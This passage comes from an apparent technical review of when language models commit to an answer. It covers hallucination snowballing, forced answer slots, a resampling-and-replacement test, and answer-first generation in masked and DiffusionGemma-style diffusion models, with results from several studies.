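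The researchers called this hallucination snowballing. The models probably favoured the wrong first word quite strongly before writing it, even though they had not yet done the calculation. Error rates were about as high when the researchers sampled at temperatures of 0.6 and 0.9 as when they used greedy selection. If most of the first words had been near ties, sampling would have brought GPT-4's error rate of 83% down towards 50%. Every question within a set had the same correct answer, so a habit of starting with the other word could account for many of the errors.

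*Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) reports snowballing from one claim to the next in Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. An unsupported claim was more likely after another unsupported claim than after a supported one, by a factor that rose with model size from 1.28 to 2.85. Some of this reflects topics a model knows little about. Among responses containing both kinds of claim, the factor rose only from 1.08 to 1.71. These are correlations between claims the models wrote themselves, so an experiment that replaced a claim would give stronger evidence that earlier text causes later errors.

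### Prompts that demand an answer too early

Some prompts contain an answer slot, a place where the next token has to be an answer whether or not the model has finished reasoning. A form may put the verdict above the explanation, or the instructions may allow only "yes" or "no". Software can enforce a slot by removing every token that isn't an allowed answer and rescaling the probabilities of those that remain.

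Suppose a model has a 90% chance of starting its reply with "Let", as in "Let me check", a 5.5% chance of starting with "yes" and a 4.5% chance of starting with "no". If the software permits only "yes" and "no", their probabilities become 55% and 45%. The model would probably have reasoned first, but the restriction forces it to answer when it only slightly favors "yes". Any later explanation then has to fit the answer already in the text.

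Zhang, Press and colleagues point out that in ordinary English, people often say yes or no before they explain. They also argue that a transformer, the type of network behind these models, can't test large numbers for primality or search a large flight map in the single step before its first word. The argument relies on standard but unproven conjectures about computation, and it applies only to problems above a certain size. When they added "Let's think step by step", the models made no errors on the senator questions, and their error rates were at most 10% on prime numbers and 30% on flights. Much of the original failure therefore came from answering before reasoning.

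A forced answer is also a response to a slot, one that the researcher has added.

### Telling real cases from artefacts

In a real output-first case, the model states an answer while other answers are still likely. Restating a list of options doesn't count, because none of them is presented as the answer. A case also doesn't count if the model has already worked out the answer but a readout fails to detect it.

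In Li and colleagues' minimum-value problem, the logit lens missed a value that the model had already derived in its text. This can happen because a model that has solved a problem may have several other words to write before the answer. Resampling could test whether the answer was already settled. If 98 of 100 continuations from that point ended in the same answer, it was settled regardless of what the lens showed.

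The choice of readout can also change whether a model's hidden states or its statements look better informed. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026), probes generally recovered hidden information about a game more accurately than the models' own statements did, except for the secret word in the game Chameleon. The researchers couldn't use their standard probes for that word, so they measured how closely the hidden states matched each candidate word's embedding, the vector that represents the word in the model. The model's statements may have been more accurate than its hidden states, or the substitute readout may have been weaker.

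Methods that search for commitment only before the written answer, as Zhang, Chen and colleagues' does, make the opposite error and miss real cases.

### A test of whether writing settled the answer

Resampling and replacement together can show whether an answer was settled before the model wrote it. For a yes-or-no question, the test has four steps:

1. Cut the trace just before the answer, sample many continuations, and record the share $s$ that end in "yes".
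2. Put "yes" at the cut, sample again, and record the share $s_{\text{yes}}$.
3. Replace "yes" with "no", leave the earlier text unchanged, and record the share $s_{\text{no}}$ that still end in "yes".
4. Add a neutral sentence at the same place to measure how much any change to the text affects the result.

If the model writes "yes" with probability $q$ at the cut and "no" otherwise, the shares are related by

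$$s = q\,s_{\text{yes}} + (1 - q)\,s_{\text{no}}$$

The effect of writing one answer instead of the other is $s_{\text{yes}} - s_{\text{no}}$. These invented results show why the test needs all three shares:

| $s$ | $s_{\text{yes}}$ | $s_{\text{no}}$ | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 99% | 2% | Open before the answer, and settled by writing it |
| 98% | 99% | 95% | Settled before, and the model corrects a wrong word |
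| 98% | 99% | 2% | Settled before, but the text can override it |
| 55% | 60% | 50% | Still open after the answer |

Writing has the same effect in the first and third rows, 97 percentage points, so replacement alone would not show which answer was settled beforehand. The third pattern is realistic, since Cox and colleagues found that a misleading trace often overturned answers that a probe had predicted almost perfectly. The second row shows that an answer can be settled even when the next word isn't. Because $q$ is 0.75, the model writes "no" a quarter of the time, but it usually corrects it.

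The continuations must be long enough for the model to change its answer, and the researcher should record the final answer in each. Asking the model what it has just answered would test only whether it can read its own text. The rival answer should also be one the model could plausibly have written at that point, because the model might correct an absurd answer when it would not correct an ordinary error.

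Shkolnikov's game already comes close to this test. The models started with no settled choice, received different options in different branches, and then followed the option they had received, as in the first row. The nearest comparison for decisions that depend on facts is Okcu and colleagues' maze, where adding a sentence changed weakly favoured moves more often than strongly favoured ones.

### A disposition or an internal representation

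The test measures which answer a model would go on to give. There are two views on whether commitment is anything more than that.

On the dispositional view, being committed to 7 just means being very likely to answer 7. Researchers can therefore measure commitment without any theory of the network's internals, even in closed models, provided they can sample enough continuations. The main difficulty is that a model may have different dispositions for different questions about the same choice.

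Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, tested whether such dispositions fit together. They asked 17 models to think of a number from 1 to 10. In separate conversations, they then asked whether the number was 1, whether it was 2, and so on, 200 times for each number. If a model holds one number $x$ before the question and answers honestly, exactly one of the ten questions should get a "yes". The probabilities of "yes" must therefore add up to 1:

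$$\sum_{i=1}^{10} P(\text{yes} \mid i) = \sum_{x} P(x) \sum_{i=1}^{10} \mathbb{1}[i = x] = 1$$

The total was below 0.05 for 11 of the 17 models, all from 2025 or earlier, because they answered "no" almost every time. One version of GPT-4o had a total of 1.085, close to the required 1, but its total was 2.18 for numbers from 1 to 3 and 0.08 for numbers from 1 to 20. A total near 1 can therefore arise by coincidence, and a low total could also come from a model that holds a number but answers "no" when asked about it.

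That version of GPT-4o answered "yes" to 7 in 60.5% of trials, and in 89.5% when the researchers lowered the temperature to 0.1. This is a strong disposition towards 7, but it is the same in every conversation. On a strict dispositional view, it counts as commitment, although it looks more like a habit than a choice made for a particular game.

Huang and colleagues also played a game in which GPT-4o answered up to 250 questions about a secret object. It contradicted itself in 86.5% of games, which they attribute to the lack of a persistent hidden choice. But when they told it the object at every step, it still contradicted itself in 79% of games, so a missing choice can't explain most of these failures.

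On the representational view, commitment is a state inside the network that represents a particular answer and that the model uses when replying to different questions. Luo and colleagues assume such a state when they interpret changing reports as a changing belief. Shkolnikov objects to inferring belief-like representations from later reports, though he doesn't deny that models have them. He points to work that reads or alters hidden states as better evidence. Two runs with the same text must contain the same representation, so his identical-state argument limits the representational view but doesn't refute it.

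The dispositional view is enough to explain the secret-number results. The representational view has more support on tasks such as the anachronism questions. On those, Cox and colleagues' probe predicted even the model's mistakes before the model began reasoning, and steering could change the answer.

An experiment could separate the views by checking whether one part of the hidden state controls the replies to many questions. A researcher would need two prompts that lead the model to different numbers, say 7 and 4. Neither number could appear in the text, because a model can look up a written number through attention, as Shkolnikov's models could when the text gave them option 8. Before adding any question, the researcher would replace the part of the hidden state that seems to represent 7 with its counterpart for 4. The researcher would then ask, in separate copies of the conversation,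 which number the model had chosen, whether it was even, and whether it was greater than 5.

If all three replies changed to fit 4 while unrelated replies stayed the same, a shared representation would be the best explanation. If only the first reply changed, the model would more likely be composing each answer when asked.

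## Diffusion language models that fix the answer before the reasoning

The models discussed so far write from left to right, so an answer printed below the reasoning is also generated after it. Diffusion language models instead fill in a stretch of text over many passes, and not necessarily from top to bottom, so the last line can become permanent while the lines above it are still blank.

### How masked diffusion works

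A masked diffusion model starts from a canvas, a fixed number of positions that all contain a placeholder called a mask. It then repeats a short loop, which *ReMaRL* (2026), a paper on decoding such models, describes:

1. The model reads the prompt and the whole canvas and predicts a token for every masked position.
2. A decoding rule selects some of those positions, often the ones where the predicted token has the highest probability.
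3. The selected tokens replace their masks and become permanent.
4. The other positions stay masked, and the model predicts them again with the new tokens in view.

Some rules can select any position on the canvas, while others work through it in blocks from left to right. Attention runs in both directions, so a permanent token at the end of the canvas can influence predictions at the beginning. The model recomputes its hidden states at every pass, so researchers have to identify each one by both pass and position.

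In an invented example, a model has to say how many eggs are left after Ann buys two boxes of 12 and uses 9. Its response is complete except for three tokens: "Two boxes hold ___ eggs. After she uses 9, ___ are left. Answer: ___." The rule makes the most probable prediction permanent at each pass.

| Pass | Total | Eggs left | Final answer | Becomes permanent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 (0.60) | 15 (0.40) | 3 (0.65) | Final answer |
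| 2 | 24 (0.80) | 3 (0.50) | 3 | Total |
| 3 | 24 | 3 (0.70) | 3 | Eggs left |

The finished text reads "Two boxes hold 24 eggs. After she uses 9, 3 are left. Answer: 3." The model produced the answer first, by subtracting 9 from one box instead of two, and then changed the 15 in the second sentence to 3 to match. The text doesn't show this order, so a reader would naturally blame the second sentence for the wrong answer. If the rule had left the last position masked for another pass, the 24 would have become permanent first and might have led the model to 15.

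### What answer-first generation costs

Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026), in *Answer First, Reason Later*, measured how often this happens. They treat a token as committed once it is visible and the model never masks it again. If $t^*$ is the median time at which the answer's tokens become permanent and $\tau$ is the median time for the reasoning printed above it, both as fractions of the run, a response is answer-first when

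$$g = t^* - \tau < 0$$

Backfill is the share of open reasoning positions that become permanent after the answer does. In the egg example, $g = 0.33 - 0.83 = -0.5$, and backfill is 100% because both open reasoning positions become permanent after the answer.

The experiment compared three decoding policies, using the same model and token scoring for each. Unrestricted decoding can select any masked position. Frontier gating can select only from a window of 16 positions starting at the leftmost mask. Semi-autoregressive decoding completes blocks of 32 positions from left to right.

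LLaDA-8B-Instruct, a model trained from scratch with masked diffusion, scored 76.9% on 1,069 GSM8K questions with unrestricted decoding and 82.5% with frontier gating. Adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt changed these scores to 74.3% and 83.2%. It also raised the share of responses in which the answer preceded the reasoning from 15.9% to 24.5% under unrestricted decoding.

Without that sentence, gating corrected 59.5% of the wrong answers in answer-first responses and only 16.4% of the other wrong answers. Difficulty is unlikely to explain the contrast, because questions that need more steps produce answer-first responses more often, and harder questions should be harder to correct.

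On MATH-500, the result depended on the model and the canvas length. LLaDA-1.5 is LLaDA with further training on preferences, and Dream-7B began as a left-to-right model that its developers converted to diffusion. Each cell gives the typical backfill under unrestricted decoding and the accuracy gain from gating, in percentage points.

| Canvas length | LLaDA-8B | LLaDA-1.5 | Dream-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
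| 256 tokens | 80%, +9.3 | 84%, +13.0 | 2%, +3.2 |
| 512 tokens | 77%, +8.1 | 80%, +6.9 | 2%, +2.4 |
| 1,024 tokens | 2%, +0.4 | 6%, +4.9 | 1%, +5.3 |

On short canvases, the LLaDA models fix an answer early and fill most of the remaining space with text around it. LLaDA-8B's median backfill on the longest canvas is 2%, but about 43% of its responses still had backfill of 10% or more. Dream usually fixes its answer after the reasoning. Its gain of 5.3 points comes mostly from 54 responses that filled the whole canvas and were all wrong. Without them, the gain falls to 1.0 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

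Dream's left-to-right origin may explain its order, but the models also differ in architecture and training data. Later answers aren't always more accurate. When Yeom and colleagues varied the gating window from 1 to 128 positions, the timing of LLaDA-8B's answers changed, but its accuracy showed no consistent trend.

### Delaying only the answer

Frontier gating changes the order of the whole response, so it can't show whether the answer's timing matters by itself. For a more direct test, Yeom and colleagues converted 640 GSM8K questions to multiple choice with four options. The canvas had 280 masked positions for reasoning and, after the words "Final answer:", one masked position for the letter. In one condition, they kept the letter's position masked until pass 140, about halfway. In the comparison condition, they did this to one reasoning token that would otherwise have become permanent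 at about the same time as the answer.

| | LLaDA-8B | LLaDA-1.5 | Dream-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with no delay | 86.7% | 87.5% | 55.3% |
| Accuracy with a reasoning token delayed | 87.5% | 88.4% | 55.8% |
| Accuracy with the answer delayed | 90.0% | 90.6% | 69.7% |
| Answers changed by delaying the answer | 7.2% | 8.0% | 24.7% |

Without a delay, the letter typically became permanent after about six passes in LLaDA-8B and two in Dream, when almost no reasoning was visible. LLaDA-8B was still right 86.7% of the time, so these early answers were much better than random guesses. Yeom and colleagues point out that every pass processes the whole question and that a few passes can accomplish a lot. The wrong options also came from other questions, which probably made them easier to rule out.

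The last row of the table bears on whether a model can express an answer before settling on it. More than 90% of the LLaDA models' answers stayed the same after well over 100 further passes, which suggests that most were already settled when they became permanent. Those that changed usually went from wrong to right. A quarter of Dream's answers changed. Any disturbance would change some answers, but delaying a reasoning token changed only 0.9% to 5.9% of them.

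Reserving a position for the answer encourages early answers. LLaDA-8B fixed its answer 2% of the way through with the reserved position and Dream 0.7%, compared with 23% and 42% in ordinary responses to MATH-500. The answer token may also matter because it influences the rest of the text unusually strongly, and the comparison token wasn't matched for influence.

### When the prompt asks for the answer first

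Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *Thinking Out of Order*. They varied the printed order by asking models to give the answer before or after the reasoning. Putting the answer first cut the GSM8K accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a left-to-right model, by 67% relative to its reasoning-first score. It cut Dream's accuracy by 46% and LLaDA-8B's by only a few per cent.

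They attribute this to the rule of selecting confident predictions first, which leaves difficult answers until later. To test this, they wrote 1,000 problems in which the model has to find secret numbers in a long passage and combine them with a formula. LLaDA had 256 passes, and the answer was placed first in the output. For $X + Y + Z$, the answer became permanent after an average of 10 passes. For $(X+Y) \times Z$ it took 63, and for $(X - Y \times Z) \times W$ it took 203. When they made the same model fix tokens from left to right, the answer became permanent after 10 to 13 passes for every formula.

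Difficult answers come later, but there is less evidence that the delay makes them correct. LLaDA solved only one of the 109 hardest problems. On $(X+Y) \times Z$, its correct answers became permanent after about 30 passes on average, well below the overall mean of 63.

Delaying the answer also explains only part of LLaDA's robustness. On these problems, LLaDA's accuracy fell from 69.0% to 57.3% when the answer came first, while Qwen's fell from 91.8% to 29.4%. (LLaDA's relative loss of 17% exceeds the 14% maximum given in the paper's abstract.) With left-to-right selection, which prevents the delay, LLaDA still scored 47.2% on answer-first prompts, keeping 18 of its 28 points of advantage over Qwen.

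Part of the remaining advantage may come from computation at positions that are still masked. *Reasoning with Latent Tokens in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) explains that the model can draw on the hidden states at these positions when it fills the next one, and that these states may serve as intermediate reasoning. The model may therefore work things out in a different order from the one in which tokens become permanent.

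### Whether the two studies conflict

The two papers' measurements agree more closely than their titles suggest. On MATH-500, Yu and colleagues found that LLaDA-8B's answers became permanent after 49 to 73 of 256 passes (19% to 29%), depending on difficulty. Yeom and colleagues report 23% for the same model and benchmark. Yu and colleagues call this late because, when the answer is printed first, left-to-right selection would fix it after about 13 passes, while Yeom and colleagues call it early because half of the reasoning is still missing.

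Difficulty also affects the two measures differently. A harder question can delay the answer and still produce more answer-first responses if it delays the reasoning even more.

Stable accuracy across two prompts doesn't show that early answers are harmless, because the model may lose accuracy under both. In Yu and colleagues' experiment, LLaDA-8B scored about 55% on GSM8K with either order, compared with 74% to 77% under Yeom and colleagues' unrestricted decoding. The difference may be due to how the experiments handled end-of-text tokens. When Yeom and colleagues stopped suppressing these tokens, LLaDA's accuracy fell to 52.8%, and 90.8% of responses contained almost nothing except an answer. Yu and colleagues list no such suppression among their settings. If their responses were similarly short, there would have been little reasoning to place before or after the answer.

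If Dream has kept some of its original left-to-right tendency, it should fix an answer early when the answer is printed first and late when it is printed last. Its large loss in Yu and colleagues' experiment and its low backfill on MATH-500 are consistent with this. But Dream filled the reserved slot at the end of the multiple-choice canvas within about two passes, so the response format can override that tendency.

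The disagreement is about whether selecting confident predictions gives the model enough time before it fixes the answer. The delay experiment is stronger evidence on this question because it changes the answer's timing directly. It shows that selecting confident predictions often works but fixes some answers too soon.

### When the prediction stops changing

These models are useful for studying commitment because they predict a token for the answer's position at every pass, even while that position is masked. Researchers can therefore track the predicted answer without adding a prompt or training a probe. *Measuring Temporal Linguistic Emergence in Diffusion Language Models* (Lu, 2026) applied the last-change rule to the prediction at each masked position. In LLaDA-8B-Base, given short Wikipedia passages with 40% of the tokens masked, numbers stabilised after an average of 3.4 of 32 passes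 and punctuation after 5.0. The passages contained no reasoning, so the experiment could not test whether answers stabilise before reasoning does. Linear probes on the final layer identified the exact token only 13% to 16% of the time, but a third of the test tokens had never appeared in the probes' training data.

The delay between stabilisation and permanence can't be negative, because a permanent token no longer changes. If the rule fixes a prediction too soon, that prediction still counts as stable from then on, even if the model would have changed it later. Only the size of the delay is informative, as with Zhang, Chen and colleagues' leads. A prediction that stayed the same for 100 passes while it was free to change is good evidence of a settled answer, but one that became permanent on its second pass is not.

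Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Language Models Know the Answer Before Decoding*, tracked LLaDA-8B's predictions for the answer on GSM8K. In an example they plot, the correct answer became the top prediction at pass 119 and stayed there until the model finalized it. Across many questions, when the model used the usual rule of favoring confident tokens, its top prediction had matched the correct answer at least once by the halfway point in 24.2% of runs. This rose to 97.2% when the rule selected positions at random.

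The abstract's claim of "up to 97%" therefore comes from random selection. The confident rule also worked in blocks of 32 tokens, while the random rule could use the whole canvas of 256. Halfway through a random run, about half of the tokens in every part of the text are visible, including those in the final calculations. The answer is much easier to predict from these than from the first half of the reasoning alone.

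A first match doesn't show that the model has committed to an answer, because its prediction can change again. Li, Zhou and colleagues kept only runs whose final output contained the correct answer, so their figures don't measure how early a model settles on a wrong one.

The stopping method tests stability more directly. It fills all remaining positions at once when the top prediction for the answer is far enough ahead of the runner-up. With this method, LLaDA-8B scored 77.9% on GSM8K using about 160 passes, compared with 77.1% using all 256. The answers had evidently settled enough by then that accuracy didn't depend on the remaining passes. *Just on Time* (2026) applies the same idea to individual tokens, finalising each one when its prediction looks stable.

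### DiffusionGemma: tokens that can change again

According to *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall et al., 2026), Google DeepMind's DiffusionGemma starts with a canvas of 256 random tokens instead of masks. At each pass, the sampler keeps tokens the model is fairly certain about and replaces the others with new random ones. Any token, including those it kept, can still change at a later pass. Longer responses use several canvases in sequence, so the model can generate an answer before its reasoning only if both are on the same canvas.

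In *Neither Parallel Nor Sequential*, Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi (2026) recorded when the sampler first accepted each token in 600 responses. They compared the order of acceptance with the order of the tokens in the text using a rank correlation, where 1 means strictly left to right and 0 means no relationship. The correlation was between 0.43 and 0.60 for mathematics, code, factual questions and open-ended requests, and about −0.04 for JSON-formatted data. On GSM8K the sampler accepted about 25 tokens at a time, so the order within each batch is unknown.

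The sampler also withdrew accepted tokens 4,524 times, and only 220 of the 600 responses had no withdrawals. First acceptance is therefore closer to a first mention than to output commitment. The correlations were similar in the responses without withdrawals, but Asaria and colleagues didn't compare the timing of the answers and the reasoning.

Engels and colleagues tracked how DiffusionGemma's answer changed when they asked it how many square numbers lie between 400 and 800, with the answer placed before the reasoning. At pass 3, its prediction was split between a one-digit and a two-digit answer, with 12 as the leading two-digit candidate. At pass 4, the leading answer was 9, which would be right if 400 itself counted. Over the next three passes, the model filled in the square roots of 400 and 800, and its answer changed to 8 with much higher confidence.

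A left-to-right model would have had to keep the 9 and could only have corrected it later in the text. In other cases, though, DiffusionGemma failed to correct itself because an early wrong answer and the words around it became so probable that the later reasoning could no longer change them. Engels and colleagues suggest that correction may depend on the answer staying uncertain until the reasoning has settled, but they don't report how often either outcome occurs.
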